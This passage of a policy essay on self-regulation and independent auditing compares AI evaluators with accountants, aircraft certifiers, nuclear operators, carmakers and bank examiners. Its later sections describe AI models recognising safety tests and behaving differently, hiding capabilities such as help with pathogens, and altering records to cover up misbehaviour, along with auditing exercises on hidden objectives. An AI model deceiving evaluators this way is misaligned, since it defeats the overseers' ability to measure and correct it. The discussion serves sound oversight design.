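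The U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) concerned dentists who kept information from the people checking their work. Dental insurers wanted x-rays so that their own consultants could judge whether a treatment was necessary. The federation forbade its members, who numbered fewer than 100, to send them. It had recruited nearly all the dental specialists around the town of Anderson, so insurers there had to visit dentists' offices or give up checking. The dentists argued that x-rays alone were a poor basis for diagnosis and that insurers might refuse to pay for care that patients needed, though one of the federation's founders had said in 1974 that "the name of the game is money."

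The Court was reluctant to condemn a professional association's rules per se, so it applied the rule of reason, but the dentists still lost easily. They were not entitled to decide for their customers that the information was unnecessary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would have a similar problem if they agreed to withhold raw evaluation results from insurers. They might be right that insurers would misread the scores, but the dentists made much the same argument about x-rays. Each company could still decide on its own to withhold its results.

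Dentists did better in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), which concerned limits on what dentists could advertise, including some promises of low prices. The FTC had condemned the limits after a "quick look", a shortened form of the rule of reason for restrictions that are obviously harmful. The Supreme Court thought the harm was not obvious, because patients find it hard to compare dentists, so a misleading advertisement could do unusual damage. It asked for a fuller inquiry, and the dentists eventually won.

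In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), chiropractors challenged an ethics rule that discouraged doctors from working with practitioners whose methods the association considered unscientific. A federal appeals court ordered a new trial under the rule of reason because the doctors said they were protecting patients. That standard allows a profession to present such a defense but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. The association lost the new trial, partly because it had not shown that a less drastic measure, such as educating the public, would have failed.

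### The European exception

The EU's Court of Justice left similar room for professional rules that restrict competition in *Wouters* (2002). The Dutch bar forbade lawyers to form partnerships with accountants, which prevented a lawyer, Wouters, from practicing in partnership with tax advisers at Arthur Andersen. The Court agreed that the rule restricted competition but upheld it because the bar could reasonably think it necessary to keep lawyers independent and protect clients' secrets. A code that barred AI evaluators from partnerships with firms that install AI systems, which would exclude an evaluator like Accenture, would have a good claim to the same treatment.

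The Court narrowed this exception in December 2023, when it held in a case about a proposed football Super League that the exception can't cover an agreement whose object is to restrict competition. A month later, it ruled that the exception could not cover minimum fees set by Bulgaria's bar. Companies can still seek a separate exemption for such an agreement, but they must prove, among other things, that the restriction is indispensable and that consumers get a fair share of the benefits. An agreement among developers to keep models off the market could well be one whose object is to restrict competition.

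### O'Keefe's argument

O'Keefe proposes that AI engineers adopt a professional code forbidding them to build unsafe AI. He argues from the American cases that a court could plausibly judge such a code under the rule of reason, provided that it meets three conditions:

1. A professional body issues it.
2. It does not directly affect prices or the level of output.
3. It tries to correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge what they are buying.

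He compares the code to medical rules against unscientific treatment and argues that engineers have little financial interest in the restriction. He says there is a respectable argument for applying the rule of reason to the code, but does not predict that the code would survive it.

O'Keefe also concedes that under *California Dental* the benefits must go to consumers, so a court would not count the protection of bystanders. This limit matters a great deal for the most serious risks. To defend a ban on models above CB-2, the engineers would have to show that it helped customers, for instance by keeping them from buying a product they couldn't tell was dangerous.

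The conditions give different results for developers, engineers and evaluators.

| Condition | Developers | AI engineers | AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professional body issues the rule | Not met: their associations represent companies | Possible, but no existing body controls who may do the work | Possible: a body like the AI Evaluator Forum could become one |
| No direct effect on price or output | Not met if the rule keeps models off the market | Doubtful, because companies can't build what their engineers refuse to work on | Met by rules on evidence and conflicts of interest, but not by agreed fees |
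| Corrects a failure that harms customers | Partly: customers know less than developers | Partly: customers know less, but the employer knows a great deal | Largely met: customers and insurers need a reviewer they can trust |

Developers can't become a profession by calling their agreement a code of ethics. A promise by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI not to release certain models would still be the kind of joint delay that carries the most antitrust risk.

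Engineers have a better case, but the condition on output is difficult for them. O'Keefe reads it as covering agreements on how much to sell, so a refusal to make a defective product falls outside it. This reading works for a rule against a known fault, such as leaking customers' passwords. It is much less convincing if "unsafe" covers every model more capable than today's, because the code would then stop a whole generation of products. Many engineers at leading developers also hold shares in their employers, so they could profit from a definition of "unsafe" that excluded a rival, and a court might suspect that the companies were acting through their staff.

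Evaluators fit best because their code could give customers more information without limiting what anyone sells. They would still have to be careful how they enforced it. In 1990, the Supreme Court ruled per se illegal an agreement by lawyers in Washington, D.C., to stop taking poor defendants' cases until the city raised their fees. Evaluators can jointly publish the access they think a good evaluation needs, as the AI Evaluator Forum did. If they agreed to refuse work from any developer that fell short, that would be a boycott, and if they also demanded higher fees, they would probably lose an antitrust case.

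### Where AI differs from a profession

AI engineers don't need a license to work. An engineer whom OpenAI dismisses for reckless work can start at a competitor the next week, whereas a doctor whom a medical board strikes off can't move to another hospital. The United States introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013, but the national body that ran it announced its end a few years later, when about 80 people had taken it. Few employers required the license, so few engineers had a reason to get it.

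A disciplinary panel also needs accepted practices to judge people against. Surgeons, for example, agree that they should count the sponges before closing a wound. AI evaluators don't yet agree on how to score a model that cheats, as METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed, so a panel could hardly punish an evaluator for choosing one scoring rule over another.

Most AI engineers are employees, which limits what they can refuse or disclose. Many doctors and lawyers are employees too, but a public board licenses a hospital doctor, and the hospital can't change the duties attached to that license. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October had no comparable duty to cite, regardless of what they had shared.

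Many professional duties are owed mainly to clients, but the people who might suffer most from a dangerous model are not the engineer's clients. A professional code can put the public first, as in engineering. Giving the public a way to enforce that duty is harder, because someone threatened by a secret model, unlike a doctor's patient, won't know whom to complain about.

### Accounting before Enron

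Accountants resemble AI evaluators more than doctors do, because they examine a company on behalf of people outside it. In 1984, the Supreme Court described the independent auditor as a "public watchdog" whose duty to investors goes beyond the relationship with the client. For most of the previous century, accountants had largely regulated themselves.

From the late 1970s, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's main association, ran a peer review program in which one accounting firm examined another's quality controls and a sample of its audits every three years. In nearly 25 years, none of the largest firms failed a review. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen in 2001 and found its controls sound, but had not examined its audit of Enron. Andersen announced the result in January 2002, a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy.

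The profession funded the Public Oversight Board, a panel of prominent outsiders that supervised these reviews. In 2000, the board planned special reviews of whether firms were following the rules on independence from their clients, and the institute cut off funding for those reviews. The reviewers had expertise that a government inspector might have lacked, but the firms controlled how far anyone could use it.

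After a still larger accounting fraud at the telephone company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The act barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audited and made chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines auditors. No more than two of the board's five members may be accountants. The SEC appoints all five members and approves the board's rules and budget. Public companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee.

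Congress left much of the profession's structure in place. States still license individual accountants, and companies still choose and pay their auditors, though a committee of independent directors now does the hiring. The old standards also lasted. According to Accounting Today's *SEC approves PCAOB quality control standard*, the accountants' institute had written the rules on firms' quality control nearly 30 years before the board set out to replace them in 2024.

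### What the inspections found

The PCAOB annually inspects audit firms with at least 100 public-company clients, and inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Its most serious findings are that a firm signed an audit opinion without enough evidence to support it. Such a finding doesn't mean that the company's accounts were false, just as a badly run biology test doesn't show that an AI model is dangerous.

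The PCAOB reported finding this fault in 46 percent of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. Inspectors choose most of the audits they inspect because they look risky, so the share for all audits is probably lower. The table shows the rates for the six largest firms, from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
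|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Two decades after Enron, public inspectors still found serious faults in more than a quarter of the Big Four audits they examined. Peer reviewers had never failed a large firm, so inspection produced information that peer review had not. But firms can also game inspections. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after obtaining secret lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and improving some of the files. A model that recognizes a safety test creates the same problem, because it may behave differently when tested.

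The sharp fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. It calculates, with the help of Anthropic's Claude, that chance alone would produce a fall this large for the Big Four about once in 14,000 times. The earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 percent. If that was the true rate, inspectors or their superiors must have left out roughly half of the faulty audits to reach 8 percent.

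The blog's evidence for this is circumstantial. The four reports all had the same date the year before, but this year their dates ranged from 21 May to 22 July, which could mean that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings. The law keeps such challenges secret, and the blog presents this explanation as speculation. The inspectors had not stopped finding problems everywhere, since they still faulted a third of the audits by BDO and Grant Thornton, though both firms had improved. Outsiders can't tell whether the work got better or the reporting became less candid, and they have the same difficulty with a developer's "safe" report.

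### A regulator under pressure

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent forty years at EY before retiring in 2019, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026). Canadian Accountant reports that the board's budget fell by about 9 percent and its staff by about 5 percent. In August the board planned to close its office for investors' interests, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

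Enforcement may be moving to the SEC, which has set up its own group to pursue auditors. The PCAOB must keep its cases secret until they end, and the SEC's chief accountant said firms "slow roll" them for this reason, according to the National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026). But the PCAOB is still pursuing enforcement. It won a court case over its disciplinary proceedings in September and created five specialist enforcement units in November, according to Prickett's *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (2026).

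The quality-control standard adopted in 2024 required the largest audit firms to appoint at least one independent outsider to evaluate the firm's judgments about its own quality controls. The new board dropped this requirement in September, a decision that bears directly on AI. Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* that Logothetis reasoned that a firm would choose, pay, evaluate and possibly remove this reviewer, who might therefore prefer to keep the firm happy. Logothetis thought a real safeguard would need independent control over appointment, pay and removal, which would be hard to arrange for private firms.

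His diagnosis would apply to most of the embedded evaluators now working at AI developers, even those that take no fee, but his remedy doesn't follow from it. The investors' representatives who advise the board wanted to keep some independent challenge, and George Botic, the member who had stayed on, regretted that the board had not kept the rule at least for the five biggest firms. A weak check can still catch some problems, if nobody mistakes it for a strong one. The SEC approved the changes on 2 November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

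### A licensed profession of AI evaluators

Legislators could build a profession for evaluators much more easily than for everyone who develops AI. They could require a licensed person to sign each legally required safety evaluation. Illinois will require audits from 2028, so evaluators there would have a reason to get licensed that software engineers never had. California's register and the FRONTIER Act deal mainly with organizations, whereas an evaluator would keep a personal license when changing employers.

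It would also give regulators a punishment they could use. Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002 after it was convicted of obstructing justice over Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Closing another large audit firm would be very disruptive because only four are left, but suspending one evaluator would not be.

Suppose a licensed evaluator earns $300,000 a year, could earn $150,000 in other work and has 20 years left before retirement. Losing the license would cost the evaluator about $3 million. If a lenient report would bring a $100,000 bonus, the evaluator has a financial reason to stay strict whenever the chance of getting caught is above about 3 percent. For the certifying firms in the earlier example, that chance had to be 20 or 50 percent. But the threat of losing a license works only if the license raises the evaluator's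 pay. Someone who could earn more at OpenAI without it would lose very little.

The entrance examination could include finding faults that the examiners had planted. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not. Such exercises could test whether evaluators can detect hidden objectives, and would gradually show which methods should become accepted practice. They would be much less suitable for testing whether evaluators can detect a model's ability to help make biological weapons, because the examiners would first have to build a dangerous model.

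The most valuable part would be a duty to report, modeled on the engineers' code. If an evaluator found an imminent danger and the developer would not deal with it, the evaluator would have to tell a named public official, even if the contract required confidentiality. The contract could still keep the finding from the public, as Transluce's agreement with OpenAI does for internal models. The report would go to officials cleared to read about weapons, so reporting need not spread dangerous details.

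Developers might respond by showing evaluators less, and evaluators afraid of losing their licenses might report every doubt. The law could reduce both problems by setting the minimum access for a required evaluation and by punishing only failures to report what a competent evaluator would have recognized as an imminent danger. Less urgent faults could stay private at first. The PCAOB already does this with criticisms of a firm's quality controls. It publishes them if the firm has not addressed them satisfactorily within 12 months, as it did with two reports in September (PCAOB, 2026).

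Licensing would also make evaluators scarcer, at least at first, and existing evaluators could write an examination that kept newcomers out. A board controlled by practicing evaluators would need active state supervision under *North Carolina Dental*. A safer board would give most of its seats to people who neither develop nor evaluate models, as Congress did with accountants, and let evaluators advise them. The board would need a compulsory fee to avoid the fate of the Public Oversight Board. But a government that controls the fee can also cut it, as the SEC has done, so legislators would have to set a minimum budget in law for the inspections to survive a change of administration.

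## Lessons from other self-certifying industries, and their limits for AI

After Enron, Congress left auditing to private firms but created a public inspector to oversee them. Companies in other industries have also vouched for their own safety, with governments holding very different amounts of power to intervene. The table compares four of these industries on the same questions.

| Case | What companies judged for themselves | Who could overrule them | What information came back | What happened |
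|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Much of the airplane's compliance with federal rules | Federal Aviation Administration | Crash investigations, company records, whistleblowers | Two crashes killed 346 people |
| US nuclear power | How well each plant was run | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Incident reports shared among all operators | Far fewer emergency shutdowns |
| Responsible Care (chemicals) | Whether they followed an industry code | Nobody outside the industry, as far as the code was concerned | Public figures on toxic emissions | Members improved no faster than other companies |
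| US cars | Compliance with federal safety standards | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Government tests, complaints, crash data | Safer cars, but some deadly defects stayed hidden for years |

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

An airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies its design. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it delegates much of the work to manufacturers. At Boeing, a unit of about 1,500 people, paid by Boeing, did this work for the FAA.

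The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, and the airplane crashed within minutes of takeoff.

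During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move part of the tail about four times as far as in the original design, and some of the FAA engineers responsible for certification didn't know. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that its members were adequately independent.

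According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several members of the unit learned of the test and did not report it to the FAA. In a 2016 survey, 39 percent of the members who answered perceived undue pressure. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but the nonpartisan inspector general also faulted the unit's independence.

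Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the airplane had complied with the rules. DOT OIG agrees that they followed the established process, but the committee concluded that the process was fundamentally flawed. Illinois's audits, which will check whether an AI developer follows its own safety framework, could fail in the same way if the framework is flawed.

The FAA also certified the MAX as a variant of an airplane it had first approved in 1967, which let it concentrate on what had changed. Anthropic similarly judged Opus 5.5 largely by its differences from Mythos 5.1. This saves a lot of work, but a modest change can be dangerous if it interacts badly with the rest of the system. DOT OIG recommended that the FAA update its rule on changed products to deal with new technology, and lists that recommendation as still open.

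After the first crash, the FAA had full authority to ground the airplane. In December 2018, the agency estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the airplane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve individual members of a manufacturer's unit, and the act limits how far it can delegate work on new safety-critical features it has not reviewed. Manufacturers must tell the FAA more about such features and must not interfere with the unit's members. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the act allows larger penalties for undue pressure. Boeing had agreed to pay $1.21 million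 to settle two cases that included allegations of such pressure. DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021) puts Boeing's criminal penalties and compensation after the crashes at more than $2.5 billion, about 2,000 times the settlement amount.

The law did not fully protect employees who check their employer's work. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing could still retaliate against members of the unit through pay and furlough rankings. But the FAA has shown that a government can withdraw delegation and restore it gradually. It took over issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX in 2019 and returned part of that work to Boeing in September 2025. A regulator could do the same with AI developers if it had the staff to do the work it took back.

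### Nuclear operators and their institute

American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and the plant's staff misread what was happening. A presidential commission found that much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, but the lesson had never reached Three Mile Island. INPO began to collect reports of such incidents and send its analysis to all the companies.

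INPO also sends teams, including experienced staff from other plants, to inspect and grade each plant. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how INPO's president showed these grades to the companies' chief executives at a private annual meeting. Executives with poor grades had to face colleagues who understood what the grades meant. The colleagues cared because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all the companies, which is why Rees calls them hostages.

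Peer pressure had its limits, as the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed. INPO criticized the plant for years, but its owner did little. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. The company took INPO's criticism much more seriously once the NRC had acted. The industry's mutual insurer added a financial incentive by requiring INPO membership and charging poorly rated plants more.

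Emergency automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, doesn't deserve all the credit, because the federal regulator, the NRC, also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Both missed serious corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid.

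INPO keeps its grades secret so that operators will be frank. When a consumer group sued to obtain some of INPO's incident reports, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them. Secrecy probably helps INPO find faults, but people who live near a plant can't see its grade or decide whether it is good enough. INPO is therefore a better model for making safety claims credible than for making them legitimate.

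AI developers also have some reason to see themselves as hostages of one another. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. An AI version of INPO could start by sharing incident reports, which carries little antitrust risk, but it would need the backing of a regulator like the NRC to deal with a member that ignored its warnings, as Peach Bottom's operator ignored INPO's.

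### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the main American chemical association adopted the Responsible Care program. Members promised to follow codes on pollution prevention and other matters, and reported on their own progress. In its early years, the program had no mandatory outside audits and no serious penalties.

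*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, reduced their toxic emissions faster than non-members. It used the emissions that federal law required plants to report, covering about 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996, and accounted for each chemical's toxicity and each plant's size and type. It found no evidence that members improved faster, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the program.

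In separate work, however, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that the program reduced the likelihood of industrial accidents by more than two-thirds. The most likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbors. Because companies chose whether to join, both results are less certain than those of an experiment would be.

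If that explanation is right, AI developers will regulate themselves best against failures that hurt them, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, and less well against dangers that fall mostly on other people, such as engineered diseases. The chemical studies were possible only because the government made all plants report the same kind of data, whether or not they had joined. Nobody could compare signatories of the White House Accord with other developers in this way, because no law requires a common measure of how dangerous their models are.

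### American cars

Under a 1966 law, a carmaker in the United States certifies that its own cars meet federal safety standards and attaches a label. It doesn't need government approval to sell a new model, whereas European governments approve a type of car before it goes on sale.

The American system of self-certification for car safety works because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards and publishes detailed test procedures, including the crash speed and the forces that instruments in a dummy may record. A manufacturer that certifies a car is therefore making a precise claim that any competent laboratory could prove false by repeating the test. NHTSA also buys ordinary cars from dealers to check them, and it can order a recall or seek fines.

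*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015), by NHTSA's Charles Kahane, estimates that these technologies saved about 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. This is good evidence that the technologies work, but it doesn't show how many people would have died if NHTSA had approved each model in advance.

The system's weakness is defects that the standard tests don't cover. General Motors sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip while the car was moving, stopping the engine and disabling the airbags. Some employees knew about the fault about a decade before GM began recalling the cars in 2014. NHTSA also received warning signs and twice decided against a formal investigation. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. The company paid NHTSA $35 million for reporting the defect late, the most the law then allowed, and Congress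 later raised the limit to $105 million.

Neither of the car industry's checks is available for a claim such as Anthropic's on CB-2. There is no public test to repeat, and customer complaints would not gradually reveal a failure that could cause a pandemic.

### Bank examiners

In his September essay, Amodei offered bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators. When Anthropic admitted METR in October, it also likened METR's staff to the permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and the company's own.

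METR and bank examiners both work on site and read internal documents, but bank examiners have the legal power to demand the bank's records, and an employee who knowingly lies to them commits a crime. If they find a serious weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", which starts a formal process for fixing it, as Moore & Van Allen's *Five Takeaways From The Clearing House Annual Conference* (2026) explains. If the bank still doesn't fix the problem, regulators can impose orders and fines or remove executives.

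METR can't compel anything, but it can speak more freely than bank examiners, who must keep most of their findings confidential. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR can publish its findings and even dispute a redaction in public, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR is also the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. SecureBio, which was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, was in the lowest tier and needed permission to publish. The specialist closest to the CB-2 claim therefore had the most limited rights, though Anthropic said it would consider expanding them after the review.

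Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He welcomed METR's access but predicted that its staff would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while also designing their own evaluations. Large banks, by contrast, have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience with the process. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

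Krell is right that six people will have to leave most of Anthropic's work unexamined, but a larger team would not be enough either. One federal regulator had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost about $6.2 billion. The examiners had received reports showing that the traders were breaking their risk limits, but they had not followed up. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. In both cases, the supervisors had the information and power to act but did so too late or too gently.

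American bank supervision has since become less demanding. Moore & Van Allen describe regulators issuing fewer "matters requiring attention" and relying more on informal observations, which banks may address in their own way. In March, *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reported risk managers' warnings that the United States was replacing supervisors with auditors. The Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat wants regulators to drop policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize a bank, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. AI developers that promise bank-style supervision should therefore specify which powers the supervisor would have.

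### No settled measure of safety

AI differs from these industries in five ways that affect how much reformers can borrow from them. The most basic is that there is no agreed measure of whether a model is safe, which mainly weakens accreditation.

People often reply that older industries also began inspecting before they had settled standards. Koivula and Tlaie, whose plan for a common fund appears above, recall a boiler explosion that killed one person at a German brewery in 1865. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first TÜV. American insurers began inspecting boilers at about the same time, almost half a century before the country's mechanical engineers issued their boiler code in 1915. The code came ten years after an explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people.

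Aviation developed in a similar way. Congress first required federal licenses for aircraft in 1926, more than 20 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight, and regulators kept rewriting the rules as airplane designs changed and crashes occurred.

These histories give good reason not to postpone AI audits until the science is complete. Letting approved methods change as evidence accumulates, as Koivula and Tlaie recommend, and testing evaluators on models with planted faults would partly make up for the gaps in the science. But boiler inspectors learned from a long series of explosions, each of which did limited damage and left wreckage to study. AI evaluators will have to learn about the worst dangers without that kind of evidence.

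### Models that change within weeks

A carmaker may build the same model for years, so one crash test can cover hundreds of thousands of cars. An AI developer that kept up the pace of Anthropic's September releases, which came three weeks apart, would release about 17 models between annual audits. Releasing models this often weakens independent review. A model can also change after its release, as Opus 5.5 did.

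Reviewers can respond by assessing the company at regular intervals instead of each product. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) did this for several developers, who gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information on how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of release dates. Bank regulators have noticed the same problem with the AI systems banks use. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that in November the OCC told its examiners that a one-time test may not be enough for a system whose behavior changes.

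A periodic review provides less information about any particular model, so a developer should also have to repeat specified tests after a large change in training, tools or safeguards. This remedy mostly requires money and staff. Developers of hosted models have an advantage over carmakers because they can change the model for every user at once, while many car owners never bring in a recalled car. But developers can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

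### A few rivals under pressure to be first

Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus had already started selling a more efficient competitor to the 737. Boeing had also agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per airplane if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator, which gave it a reason to play down how much the MAX differed from earlier 737s. The American nuclear operators that belonged to INPO in the 1980s were mostly regional monopolies, so a company could help another plant without losing customers to it. AI developers compete for customers, so they are much more like Boeing than like those operators.

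Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* (December 2024) that without hard constraints, developers can easily persuade themselves to cut tests "a little bit short" to stay in the race. Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed how the industry should slow down.

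Competition particularly weakens disclosure, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November study showed. INPO's members had much less to fear from telling one another what had gone wrong.

Amodei believes that competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they rejected which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He reports that those companies then became much more interested in the practice. This may well work for visible practices that appeal to engineers, but Responsible Care suggests that it will work less well when the benefits go to strangers and nobody can check the results. Amodei himself calls the race to the bottom "very real" and wants legislation that includes audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI development. A law that applies to every leading developer is the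 best remedy because it protects careful companies without a private agreement between them, though they would still face competitors in other countries.

### Rare and irreversible harm

Most regulators learn from failure. The 2020 aviation law followed two crashes, INPO followed a meltdown, and Responsible Care followed Bhopal. This pattern weakens state supervision of AI, because a supervisor that acts only after a catastrophe may act too late.

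A clean record is also much weaker evidence of safety for AI than for airplanes. If an airliner makes a million flights without a crash, its risk is very unlikely to be above about three in a million per flight. But if a developer released 20 models that each carried a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, there would still be a 12 percent chance that none of them caused one. This calculation treats every release as equally risky, which makes a clean record look more informative than it is, since later models are more capable than earlier ones.

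The usual remedy is to study near misses, as INPO does. The Hugging Face incident was useful because nobody was hurt and investigators could read what the agents had written to each other. But a near miss with a biological weapon might consist of a few conversations in which a model helped someone who later gave up, and the developer might never notice them. The FAA's decision after the Lion Air crash also shows how hard it is to act on an estimate, even an estimate of many deaths. Legislators could make this easier by deciding in advance which incidents or test results require a developer to restrict a model until someone has investigated. Some of those restrictions would be unnecessary, but that is acceptable if the alternative is a pandemic.

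### Systems that behave differently when tested

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and controlled the car's pollution during them. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In the United States, carmakers certify safety themselves but need government approval on emissions, and the government had approved these cars based on the tests.

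Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by attaching instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models.

Evidence of evaluation awareness suggests that an AI model could have the same effect without any engineer intending it. This weakens independent review even when the reviewer is honest, competent and free to publish. It also weakens the other conditions, because an accreditor would approve a method that the model can recognize as a test, the developer would disclose a misleading score in full, and a supervisor would act on that score.

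The remedy in Volkswagen's case was to measure cars in ordinary use. Developers can similarly monitor their models in use inside the company, and embedded evaluators can examine the records. Amodei wants such evaluators to look at training as well as finished models, and to check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him.

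But unlike a car with instruments on its exhaust pipe, an AI agent may be able to alter the records of what it has done. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and recommended protecting monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. Monitoring ordinary work also reveals little about how a model would respond to rare requests. A model might behave honestly in millions of programming tasks and still hide, during a biology test, that it could help someone make a new pathogen.
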